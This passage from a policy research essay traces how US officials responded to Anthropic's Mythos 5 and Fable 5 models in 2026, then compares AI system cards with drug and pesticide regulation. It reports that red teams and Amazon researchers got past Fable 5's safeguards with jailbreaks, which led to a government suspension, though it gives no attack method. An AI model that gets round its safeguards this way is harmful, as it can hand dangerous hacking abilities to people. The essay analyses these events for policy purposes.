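The very strict proposals had therefore been dropped before the draft leaked. According to Axios, some people still pushed for compulsory testing in the final negotiations, but Sacks secured the shorter window and kept the framework voluntary.

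The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 30 days to make protecting federal computer systems a priority. It tells the Treasury to form a "clearinghouse" in which government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Agencies also have 60 days to set up a classified test of new models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA will use this test to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

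CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to Mythos but concludes that the model barely changed the administration's overall approach. Five leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The order mostly extended this practice to more agencies.

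Still, some features of the order may have come from Anthropic. Like Project Glasswing, it gives defenders a head start by letting trusted partners use a powerful model first. Its test for new models covers only hacking, which was the subject of both of Anthropic's launch posts but of only a small part of the system card. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order.

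Officials could have found the same ideas elsewhere, since security researchers have long warned software makers about flaws before telling the public. And Anthropic publicly supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but the order created no such power.

### A senator's footnotes

The day after Trump signed the order, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent about AI and the security of banks. Her letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) is unusually useful evidence because its footnotes identify her sources. She relies mainly on New York Times articles for what Mythos can do, along with Anthropic's page on Project Glasswing. She cites neither the system card nor the British tests, although both had been public for weeks. Anthropic's claims seem to have reached her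 largely through journalists.

Warren used them to support causes that predated Mythos. She asked the Treasury to reverse its deregulation of large banks and the cuts to the government's cybersecurity agency, which had lost almost a third of its staff in 2025. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying.

One of Warren's questions was how much Mythos had changed the Treasury's guidance to bank regulators on a proposed rule. There is little direct evidence of the model's influence on policy, and a full answer would provide some.

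### Fable 5: four days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 as the safeguarded version of Mythos 5. This time the developer offered reassurance and outsiders raised the alarm.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times before the release and that they had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

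The institute's public account was less comforting. On launch day Xander Davies, who leads its red team (staff who attack a system to test it), posted that the team had found a jailbreak within a few hours and made "substantial progress" toward a universal one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) found no clear sign that this result influenced what the US government did next. If it didn't, the US government disregarded a public warning from an allied government's testers and acted three days later on a private warning from a company.

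That company was Amazon, whose researchers had found their own way past the safeguards. On June 11 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Jassy also stressed his concern about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios.

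Amazon was more independent of Anthropic than Anthropic's own staff, but it was not neutral. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which gave it a reason not to damage the company. It is also unclear who initiated the tests. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

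On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring access by any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

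*Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among the partners that lost access. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that such models raise serious cybersecurity concerns but objected to measures that discriminate against partners.

### Two accounts of the suspension

Sacks gave the administration's version the next day, writing that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and was surprised that a company with Anthropic's reputation would not cooperate (quoted in Reece, 2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's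 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this release would be the first test of the June 2 order.

Besides relying on Amazon, officials ran the findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof", according to a White House official quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026).

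Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything. It said the letter gave no specific reason for the order and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and concluded that the researchers had obtained a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) recounts that a group of cybersecurity experts later wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem.

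Both sides accept that someone got past a safeguard and that Anthropic considered this minor. They disagree about whether the company refused to act and how dangerous the result was. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that all of them could produce the most serious item in Amazon's report, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability. This is good evidence that the finding was not unusually dangerous, but it comes from the company with the most at stake. The NSA's review, which is not public, might contradict it.

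The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this concern when they discussed the jailbreak.

Officials and Anthropic had already quarrelled over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access, but Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the episode damaged trust and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before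 Fable's release. If so, Amazon gave officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted to do.

Anthropic had also fought with the Pentagon earlier in the year over the use of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, but an official told Axios that people who had argued for giving the company another chance now felt "They screwed us" (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026).

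### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more.

The government let Mythos 5 return on June 26 for a limited group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says is more than 99% effective at stopping the technique Amazon reported. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

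This was a much closer inspection than any official is known to have made before the bank meeting in April. But most of what the public knows about the results comes from Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI rejecting the first fixes, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong in general but had one serious gap. A published CAISI report could settle this.

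Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. "Approve" is a surprising word from an administration that had ruled out compulsory licensing four weeks earlier. A person familiar with the matter had already told Axios that the suspension amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". Anthropic complied with the export-control letter within hours, although Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress never designed the powers it relied on for publicly accessible AI systems.

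American policy had moved further by the end of June than the voluntary order suggests. Trump's officials used an existing power to stop one AI release, although they wouldn't create a general power to stop releases.

### Whether Anthropic's warnings prepared officials

Anthropic had spent two months telling the government that models like Mythos were dangerous in the wrong hands, and there is some direct evidence that officials remembered this in June. In Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks notes that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argues that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. On this reasoning, the bypass was serious because of the model behind it, regardless of what Amazon's researchers had got out of it.

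An administration official similarly told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. Bessent had also led the response to Mythos in April, and Jassy called him in June.

So officials believed Anthropic about the danger of its model but not about the safeguards. These positions were consistent. The company was losing money every day that Fable was unavailable, so officials had good reason to discount its reassurances. They also had some reason to discount the April warnings, which had been good publicity, but by June they no longer depended on those warnings because the NSA had been using Mythos for at least a month and the British institute had published its tests.

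The warnings didn't set off the suspension, since officials had already heard them when they let the release go ahead on June 9. The new factor was the calls that came from Amazon and other companies over the next three days, though the warnings may well have made those calls sound more alarming.

The experts' letter is the best evidence that something besides the bypass affected the decision. If other leading models had the same weakness, and officials issued an order only for Anthropic's, they must have seen either the model or the company differently. The reason might have been Anthropic's warnings, Mythos's greater capability, or distrust of Anthropic. All three probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much each did.

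### How strong the case for influence is

The official responses had different sources, and the system card doesn't look like the main one for any of them.

| Government response | What officials had by then | Most likely main source |
|---|---|---|
| US bank meeting, April 7 | Private talks with Anthropic, and documents published that day | Private talks |
| Bank of Canada meeting, April 10 | Anthropic's publications and news of the US meeting | Publications and press, perhaps with private contacts |
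| IMF spring meetings, mid-April | The same, plus the British tests | Publications and press |
| Executive order, June 2 | Talks with Anthropic, the NSA's own use of Mythos, and the British tests | Impossible to separate |
| Warren's letter, June 3 | Everything public | Press |
| Fable suspension, June 12 | Amazon's findings, the NSA's review, and Anthropic's reassurances | Amazon's findings |

The case that developers' documents influenced governments is strongest for April. Officials set aside other business and acted within days of hearing from Anthropic, in some places without any way to test the model. The documents very probably changed the agenda if launch posts and private briefings are counted among them, but there is little evidence that system cards alone did.

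A sceptic could reply that officials were responding to Mythos itself, and that Anthropic only told them what it could do. Anthropic's claim about the model's ability to exploit flaws was roughly accurate, and Epoch AI's trend implies that some company would have had a similar model by about November. Without Anthropic's warning, governments might have learned of the danger from a competitor or from an attack. On this view, Anthropic mostly influenced when officials learned of the danger and which danger they heard about first. That is still influence, but it is less troubling than the power to invent a threat.

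The evidence that Anthropic influenced policy is weaker. The order's voluntary framework included little that developers weren't already doing, and a few phone calls from businessmen were apparently enough to delay it. An adviser who had accused the company of fear-mongering also got much of what he wanted, which is hard to explain if Anthropic's account controlled the government's response.

A few comparisons help, though none is clean:

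- **Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.** California's advisers cited Google's early warning about this model and cyberattacks, but no emergency meeting of bank chiefs is known to have followed. A statement in a model card is evidently not enough by itself. Google's claim was also much weaker than Anthropic's.
- **OpenAI's GPT-5.5.** This model did as well as the first version of Mythos on one of the British institute's simulated networks, yet it caused much less alarm. Anthropic's louder warnings might explain this, but so might the order of events, since officials had no need to call the banks in twice.
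- **OpenAI's GPT-5.6.** In late June the White House asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of this model, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Hostility to Anthropic therefore can't explain all of the government's new caution. But the request came after the Fable suspension, which may have set the pattern.

A better test would compare two models of similar ability, one released with dramatic warnings and one without, before officials had reacted to either. Such a comparison is unlikely now. Researchers could instead interview officials who attended the IMF meetings and compare those whose governments could test Mythos with those whose governments couldn't. If both groups were equally alarmed, testing probably contributed little to their alarm.

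Government records would be more decisive:

1. The Treasury's calendars and emails would show when Bessent decided to call the bank chiefs. If he decided before Anthropic briefed anyone, Anthropic wasn't the cause.
2. The briefing papers for Vance and Bessent would show whether their staff had copied Anthropic's claims, summarised the news or added intelligence of their own.
3. Earlier drafts of the executive order, with agencies' comments, would show who proposed giving trusted partners early access and who removed compulsory testing.
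4. The NSA's first assessment of Mythos would be especially useful if it is dated before April 7, because it would mean that the government had checked the claims before acting on them.
5. Amazon's report and the NSA's review of it would show whether officials in June were reacting to what the researchers had found or to what they already believed about the model.

The NSA's records may be the most informative and the hardest to get. Görgen notes that the intelligence agencies' evaluations are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the June 2 order also classifies the government's new tests of hacking ability.

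## What drug regulation shows

When American officials had to judge Mythos and Fable, they had no settled procedure for checking what the developer told them. Drug regulators also get most of their evidence from the seller, but they have had such a procedure for decades. A drug company designs the trials, pays for them and writes up the results in a dossier, the file of studies it submits to show that its product is safe and works. The FDA, which approves medicines in the United States, hardly ever runs its own trials.

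### How the FDA checks a dossier

An American drug approval goes roughly like this:

1. Before the company tests the drug on people, it files its plans with the FDA, which can block a trial it considers unsafe. The staff who later judge the drug usually follow its development from this point.
2. The plan for each trial, called a protocol, names the main outcome in advance and specifies how the company will analyse it.
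3. The company submits its results using those methods, along with data on individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis and can do their own.
4. Inspectors visit some of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the original records with the submitted data.
5. The FDA approves the drug or refuses it. The company can't legally sell the drug without approval.

The second step makes a lucky success much less likely. Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. If the company can pick its main outcome afterwards, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent success to report. Naming the main outcome in advance reduces that chance to 5%.

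European regulators check less. The National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), from the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that they didn't ask for data on individual patients, although they could demand it at 48 hours' notice. They would have needed more analysts to use it. European and British regulators told the auditors that they knew of no drug approved on false or incomplete data, but a regulator that doesn't look at the raw data is less likely to notice problems in it.

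### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The FDA knows about trials before they start, so its files can show what companies later leave out. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients, with articles in medical journals. Erick Turner had once reviewed drugs for the agency.

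| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as a success anyway | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared to be successes. The FDA judged 38 of the 74 (51%) to be successes. Journal articles presented 11 trials as successes when the FDA had not, and in all 11 the drug had failed on the main outcome named in the protocol. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to a more favorable result.

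The missing trials also made the drugs look stronger. Researchers often measure a drug's advantage over a placebo in standard deviations, and usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The average was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was about a third too high. All 12 drugs still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined the trials.

The study excluded articles that covered several trials, so it probably counted some trials as unpublished when they had appeared in such articles. Its data also don't show whether companies failed to submit the bad results or journals rejected them.

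A system of checks can give the government an accurate picture while leaving everyone else with the company's version. The FDA had seen the negative trials, but most doctors and patients hadn't, and the agency did little to tell them. For the eight older drugs, the researchers had to use paper copies of reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

The FDA saw the negative trials and still approved the drugs. It has usually asked for two successful trials, and a drug that has them can be approved even if other trials failed. The antidepressant vilazodone, approved in 2011, had two successful trials and five failed ones. Several of the failed trials tested lower doses than the successful ones, which may explain some of the failures, but the company published none of the five.

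### What trial registration changed

The vilazodone figures come from a follow-up study, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), which examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then the rules on disclosing trials had changed. The US government had opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but companies were slow to use it. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose 73% in five months. A 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies to post basic results.

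The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and journals reported all 15 that way. Journals accurately reported seven of the other 15 (47%), compared with 11% of such trials for the older drugs. Six never appeared, and two appeared only in a combined analysis that made them look successful. Journals exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had most clearly approved.

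Registration probably helped. The researchers list no registry number for any of the six unpublished trials, and they found no selective reporting for the two newest drugs. But lawsuits and bad publicity were also pushing companies to report more fully, and four drugs are a small sample. Enforcement has also been weak. The researchers say the US government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results uncollected.

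### Who pays for the trial

Selective publication is one way a sponsor can influence the evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, looks at the overall effect of sponsorship. Cochrane is an international non-profit that reviews medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

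Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that the product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often.

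Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. But a company can run a trial well and still favour its drug, for example by comparing it with a weak dose of a rival. An inspector who checks only whether the company followed good procedure would miss this, and auditors of AI developers' testing could make the same mistake.

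The review can't prove that sponsorship caused the difference, because companies may fund drugs that are more likely to work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different sponsors. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial. Unpublished trials explained an important part of the gap, and registering trials in advance may reduce it.

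The evidence is much weaker on harms, which are closer to what governments want to know about AI. Only four papers in the Cochrane review compared how sponsored and independent studies reported harms. The estimate was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might have been either more or less reassuring than independent ones. Turner's two studies didn't cover safety at all. Drug research therefore provides good reason to expect sellers to exaggerate benefits, but much less information about how far they understate dangers.

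### Tamiflu

Several governments relied on Roche's account of its flu drug Tamiflu, and outsiders later obtained the full records. Roche won approval for the drug in the United States in 1999 and in the EU in 2002. Nobody seriously disputes that Tamiflu shortens flu symptoms slightly, but governments stockpiled it for pandemics largely because they also expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia, and so keep people out of hospital.

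Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most official statements of this claim to a single 2003 article, which Roche had supported. The article combined ten of Roche's trials, only two of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals (*Reporting bias in medical research*).

The FDA had the data from these trials and didn't accept the claim. It made Roche state on the label that Tamiflu had not been shown to reduce complications, and it cited the company for promoting the drug as if it had. The EU's regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), accepted some evidence of fewer complications. It didn't have the full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it hadn't asked for them.

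Yet the US health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention repeated the claim the FDA had rejected, and by 2009 the United States had spent nearly $1.5 billion on its stockpile. Doshi and colleagues complain that the FDA never publicly challenged the other agencies. So even a regulator that examines the evidence properly may have little influence on the rest of its government.

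British officials had some warning too. The government bought its first stockpile in 2006 without a business case, because bird flu made it seem urgent. The next year, a Cabinet Office review found no published evidence that such drugs reduced deaths and very little that they reduced complications. Scientific advisers still recommended that the government's model assume a 40% to 50% cut in both hospital admissions and deaths, which they had inferred from the limited published evidence and some unpublished work. The health department's business case used that model and estimated that, in the worst case, a package of measures including a larger stockpile would have a net benefit of about £32 billion a year. But it also found that a stockpile for 50% of the population would add little benefit over one for 25% if the people most at risk were treated first. Britain eventually spent £424 million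 on Tamiflu, according to the National Audit Office.

### What the full reports changed

Cochrane's reviewers had themselves concluded in 2006 that Tamiflu worked. While they were updating that review in 2009, someone pointed out that it relied on the 2003 article and that most of the trials behind the article were unpublished. The reviewers asked Roche for the data. Roche offered a contract that would have required them to keep both the data and the contract secret, and the reviewers declined. In December 2009, Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials within days, but then sent only about 3,200 pages of extracts. The EMA released tens of thousands more pages in 2011 in response to a freedom-of-information request. In April 2013, Roche agreed to hand over the rest.

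A full clinical study report can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed results. The reviewers had only parts of these reports by 2012, but they had already learned from them of serious adverse events in trials whose published articles mentioned none.

The finished review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), used 107 full reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza. In adults, Tamiflu cut the time until symptoms eased from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused nausea in about one in 28 adults who took it and vomiting in one in 22. Taking it in advance reduced people's chances of coming down with flu.

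The reviewers couldn't determine whether Tamiflu reduced complications, because none of the trials had defined pneumonia. Patients on Tamiflu reported less pneumonia, but the benefit wasn't significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. From full access, the reviewers learned that Roche's trials could never have established the official claim, though not that the claim was false.

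Defenders of the drug reasonably reply that including patients who turned out not to have flu, as the Cochrane reviewers did, would dilute its measured effect. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites a later analysis, funded by Roche, that found the benefit only in patients with laboratory-confirmed flu. Observational studies from the 2009 pandemic also suggested fewer deaths among hospital patients given the drug, though such studies are less reliable than trials. The National Audit Office thought a stockpile was probably justified even on cautious assumptions, because a pandemic could do so much damage.

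Tom Jefferson, who led the Cochrane review, also came to have a financial stake in the dispute. He sued Roche under a US law that lets successful whistleblowers keep part of the money recovered, and dropped the case in 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *Hoffmann-La Roche Whistleblower Drops Tamiflu Fraud Suit*, 2023).

Later evidence mostly supports the sceptics on milder flu. *Antiviral Medications for Treatment of Nonsevere Influenza* (2025) combined 73 trials of flu drugs and found that Tamiflu had little or no effect on hospital admissions, even in high-risk patients. A specialist quoted in CIDRAP's *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices* disputes the paper's interpretation. The World Health Organization still recommends Tamiflu for severe flu, but only conditionally, and *Summary of WHO clinical practice guidelines for influenza* (2026) rates the evidence behind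 the organization's advice on flu treatments as low or very low certainty.

In 2014, British MPs concluded that NICE, which decides which treatments the health service should use, should obtain the full methods and results of every relevant trial (UK Parliament's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works*). NICE had no automatic right to see what Roche had given regulators about Tamiflu, so it had to ask the company separately, and it had no routine way to check that it received the same material.

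### Vioxx and the limits of any dossier

Even a regulator with full access to a drug's dossier can't find a harm that the trials were too small or too short to detect. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a company that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one death. An increase in a common illness can be even harder to spot, because each case looks like one that would have happened without the drug.

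This happened with Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. Merck designed it to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers, and tens of millions of people took it. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it could prevent growths in the colon found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 1.5 in every 100 people taking Vioxx in that trial had such an event each year, compared with 0.8 taking a placebo. At those rates, a six-month trial with 500 people in each group would average about four events with Vioxx and two with the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

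But a large trial published in 2000 had already found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. According to Doshi and colleagues, the FDA was concerned about the heart risk and someone proposed a trial to test it, but nobody ran one. The dossier's limits explain why the FDA approved the drug in 1999, but not why it stayed on sale for four years after those results.

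AI models raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's 24-hour review of an early version of Mythos Preview missed behaviour that appeared over the following weeks of use inside the company. A developer that hosts its model can at least switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### A regulator paid by the companies it regulates

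The FDA also depends on drug companies for money. Since 1992, Congress has let it charge them for reviewing their drugs, and in return the agency works to deadlines. These fees now pay for well over half of its drug review programme. Critics worry that an agency funded this way will treat companies as customers.

The fees made reviews faster. Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in 2002 that the typical approval time for a standard new drug had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Safety problems later led companies to withdraw about 3.5% of the drugs approved in the first eight years of fees, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. With so few withdrawals, that difference could well be due to chance. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved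 at least 140,000 years of life and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

The most worrying evidence concerns the deadlines. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, the likely cause is rushed work, which could also happen at an agency funded entirely by taxpayers.

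The way the fees work also limits the danger. A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves its drug or not, and it can't take its application to a friendlier American regulator. An AI developer that hires outside testers can choose different ones next time. For AI, who chooses the testers may therefore matter more than who pays them.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Drug companies and AI developers both run most of the tests on their own products, know the most about them and gain if officials like the results. But a system card is more like a journal article than the dossier a drug company submits to regulators. The developer chooses which results to include after seeing them, and readers usually get summaries instead of the underlying data. An official who relies on the card is in much the same position as a doctor who relied on journals to judge antidepressants.

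Drug approval is also designed for products that stay the same. A pill sold in ten years will contain the same molecule as the one in the trial, but Mythos Preview improved markedly on AISI's tests within weeks. Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, while the FDA's target for a standard review is about ten months. A similar approval system for AI would need much faster reviews, or a rule about which changes to a model require a new review.

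Regulators and drug companies have also had decades to agree on what to measure. Trials of antidepressants score patients on standard questionnaires, and both sides know before the trial what counts as success. There is no such agreement on when a model "meaningfully helps" a novice build a weapon, or on whether a model's refusal in a test shows that it can't help. The difference between the two fields is smaller than this suggests, since Roche's trials never defined pneumonia, but a drug regulator can insist on a definition before the next trial begins.

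The biggest difference is that drug regulators can keep a product off the market. Drug companies hand over patient data because they can't sell the drug otherwise. California's SB 53 only requires a developer to publish its report by the time it releases the model, and no official has to accept the report first. The EU's AI Office can demand more, including access to the model, but the code of practice lets a company release a model without waiting for the Office's approval. Even regulators that can refuse approval depend on the information companies give them, and pesticide makers have withheld studies from regulators.

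The FDA's list of the trials that companies planned would be easier to copy. Turner could show that journals were hiding failures only because that list existed. There seems to be no comparable list of the tests that AI developers plan to run on their models, so nobody can work out what share of the results their system cards leave out. Developers could file their test plans with a government office before testing begins, and that office wouldn't need the power to block a release.

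## What chemical and pesticide regulation shows

The European Union has kept a list of this kind for pesticide studies since 2021. Before then, manufacturers had to submit every study they had done, but officials could not reliably check whether any were missing. Wagner studied information capture in chemical regulation, where most tests look for harm. The field's history is therefore better evidence than drug research on whether companies understate danger.

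### How a dossier becomes an approval

Mie and Rudén (2023), in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, describe how the EU approves a pesticide's active ingredient:

1. The manufacturer submits a dossier with full study reports, summaries and its own assessment of the risks. It has usually paid a commercial laboratory to run the studies, interpret the results and write the reports.
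2. One member state, called the rapporteur, evaluates the dossier with help from another and writes an assessment report.
3. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) invites comments on that report from the public, the manufacturer and other governments, then convenes a meeting of experts.
4. EFSA publishes its conclusions. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) separately considers whether the ingredient needs a hazard classification, working from the same assessment report.
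5. The European Commission approves or refuses the ingredient, with the backing of a large enough majority of member states.
6. National authorities decide which products containing it may go on sale.

At least four public bodies examine the ingredient, but most of their evidence comes from one dossier. If the manufacturer leaves out a study, they can all make the same mistake. They do have the full reports of the submitted studies, which readers of a system card don't, and they can disagree with the manufacturer's interpretation.

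### Register first, check later

Most industrial chemicals in the EU come under a looser system called REACH. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), under the slogan "no data, no market". ECHA first checks that the registration dossier contains every required part, without assessing the quality of the data. The company then gets a registration number and can sell the chemical. Later, ECHA selects some dossiers for a compliance check to see whether the data meet the legal requirements.

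In the early years, even the completeness check was weak. *Advancing REACH* (Führ, Schenten and colleagues, 2020), a study for the German Environment Agency, found that ECHA had accepted dossiers with no meaningful information because its check was purely technical. ECHA tightened the check in 2016 after losing an appeal case, but companies that had already registered kept their registration numbers. These included the makers of known carcinogens and of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities, because those chemicals had the earliest registration deadlines.

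California's SB 53, with no official approval before release, is more like REACH than like pesticide approval.

### How many dossiers fail

Führ and colleagues collected ECHA's results. German authorities also ran their own project, which produced the early figures in the German Environment Agency's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*. The project also produced an interim report from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR, 2018) and a later report on medium-volume chemicals, *REACH Compliance*, by Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020).

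| Who checked | Dossiers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA, to the end of 2017 | 1,350, for chemicals above 1,000 tonnes a year | 69% failed at least one requirement |
| ECHA, to the end of 2017 | 430, for 100 to 1,000 tonnes | 77% failed at least one |
| ECHA, 2018 and 2019 | All volumes | About 75% failed at least one |
| German authorities, first screening | 1,814, above 1,000 tonnes | 58% failed at least one of seven requirements, and 27% failed two or more |
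| German authorities, 2018 | More than 3,800, above 100 tonnes | For the average requirement, 32% of high-volume and 19% of medium-volume dossiers failed, and about 37% were unclear |
| German authorities, 2020 | 100 to 1,000 tonnes | At least 24% of the entries checked failed |

ECHA's figures may overstate the problem, because for several years the agency targeted dossiers that software had flagged for likely gaps. The later German figures look lower partly because they count single requirements instead of whole dossiers. If each of eight entries in a dossier had a 24% chance of failing, independently of the others, 89% of dossiers would have at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in the worst dossiers, so the true share would be lower. Campaigners missed this distinction. Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant* reports their claim that about a third of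 high-volume chemicals broke the rules, but the first German screening had found at least one failure in 58% of dossiers.

A failed check means information is missing or poorly justified, not that the chemical is dangerous. According to BfR, companies departed from the standard tests in about 70% of the entries it assessed, often by using data on a similar chemical. The law allows this, partly to reduce animal testing, but many companies didn't show that the substitute data were good enough.

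Weak penalties explain a lot of this. Suppose a company can skip a €100,000 test, and ECHA has a 5% chance of checking its dossier. If a company that fails the check only has to do the test after all, skipping it costs €5,000 on average. Raising the chance of a check to 20% brings that to €20,000, so the company still saves €80,000 on average. It can also keep selling the chemical in the meantime. Führ and colleagues propose withdrawing registration numbers and naming companies that fail badly. ECHA blacks out their names when it publishes its decisions.

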